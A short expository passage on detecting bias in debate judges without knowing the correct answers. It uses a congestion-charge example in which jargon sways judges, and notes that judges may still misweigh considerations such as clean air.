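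Researchers can still find some faults in a judge without knowing the right answers. Liu and colleagues measured how much rhetoric swayed people towards the side using it, and the same method would work for debates about a congestion charge. If judges favour the charge more often when its supporters use jargon, they are responding to something irrelevant to whether the city should adopt it. Removing the jargon would correct that fault, but the judges might still give too much or too little weight to clean air.
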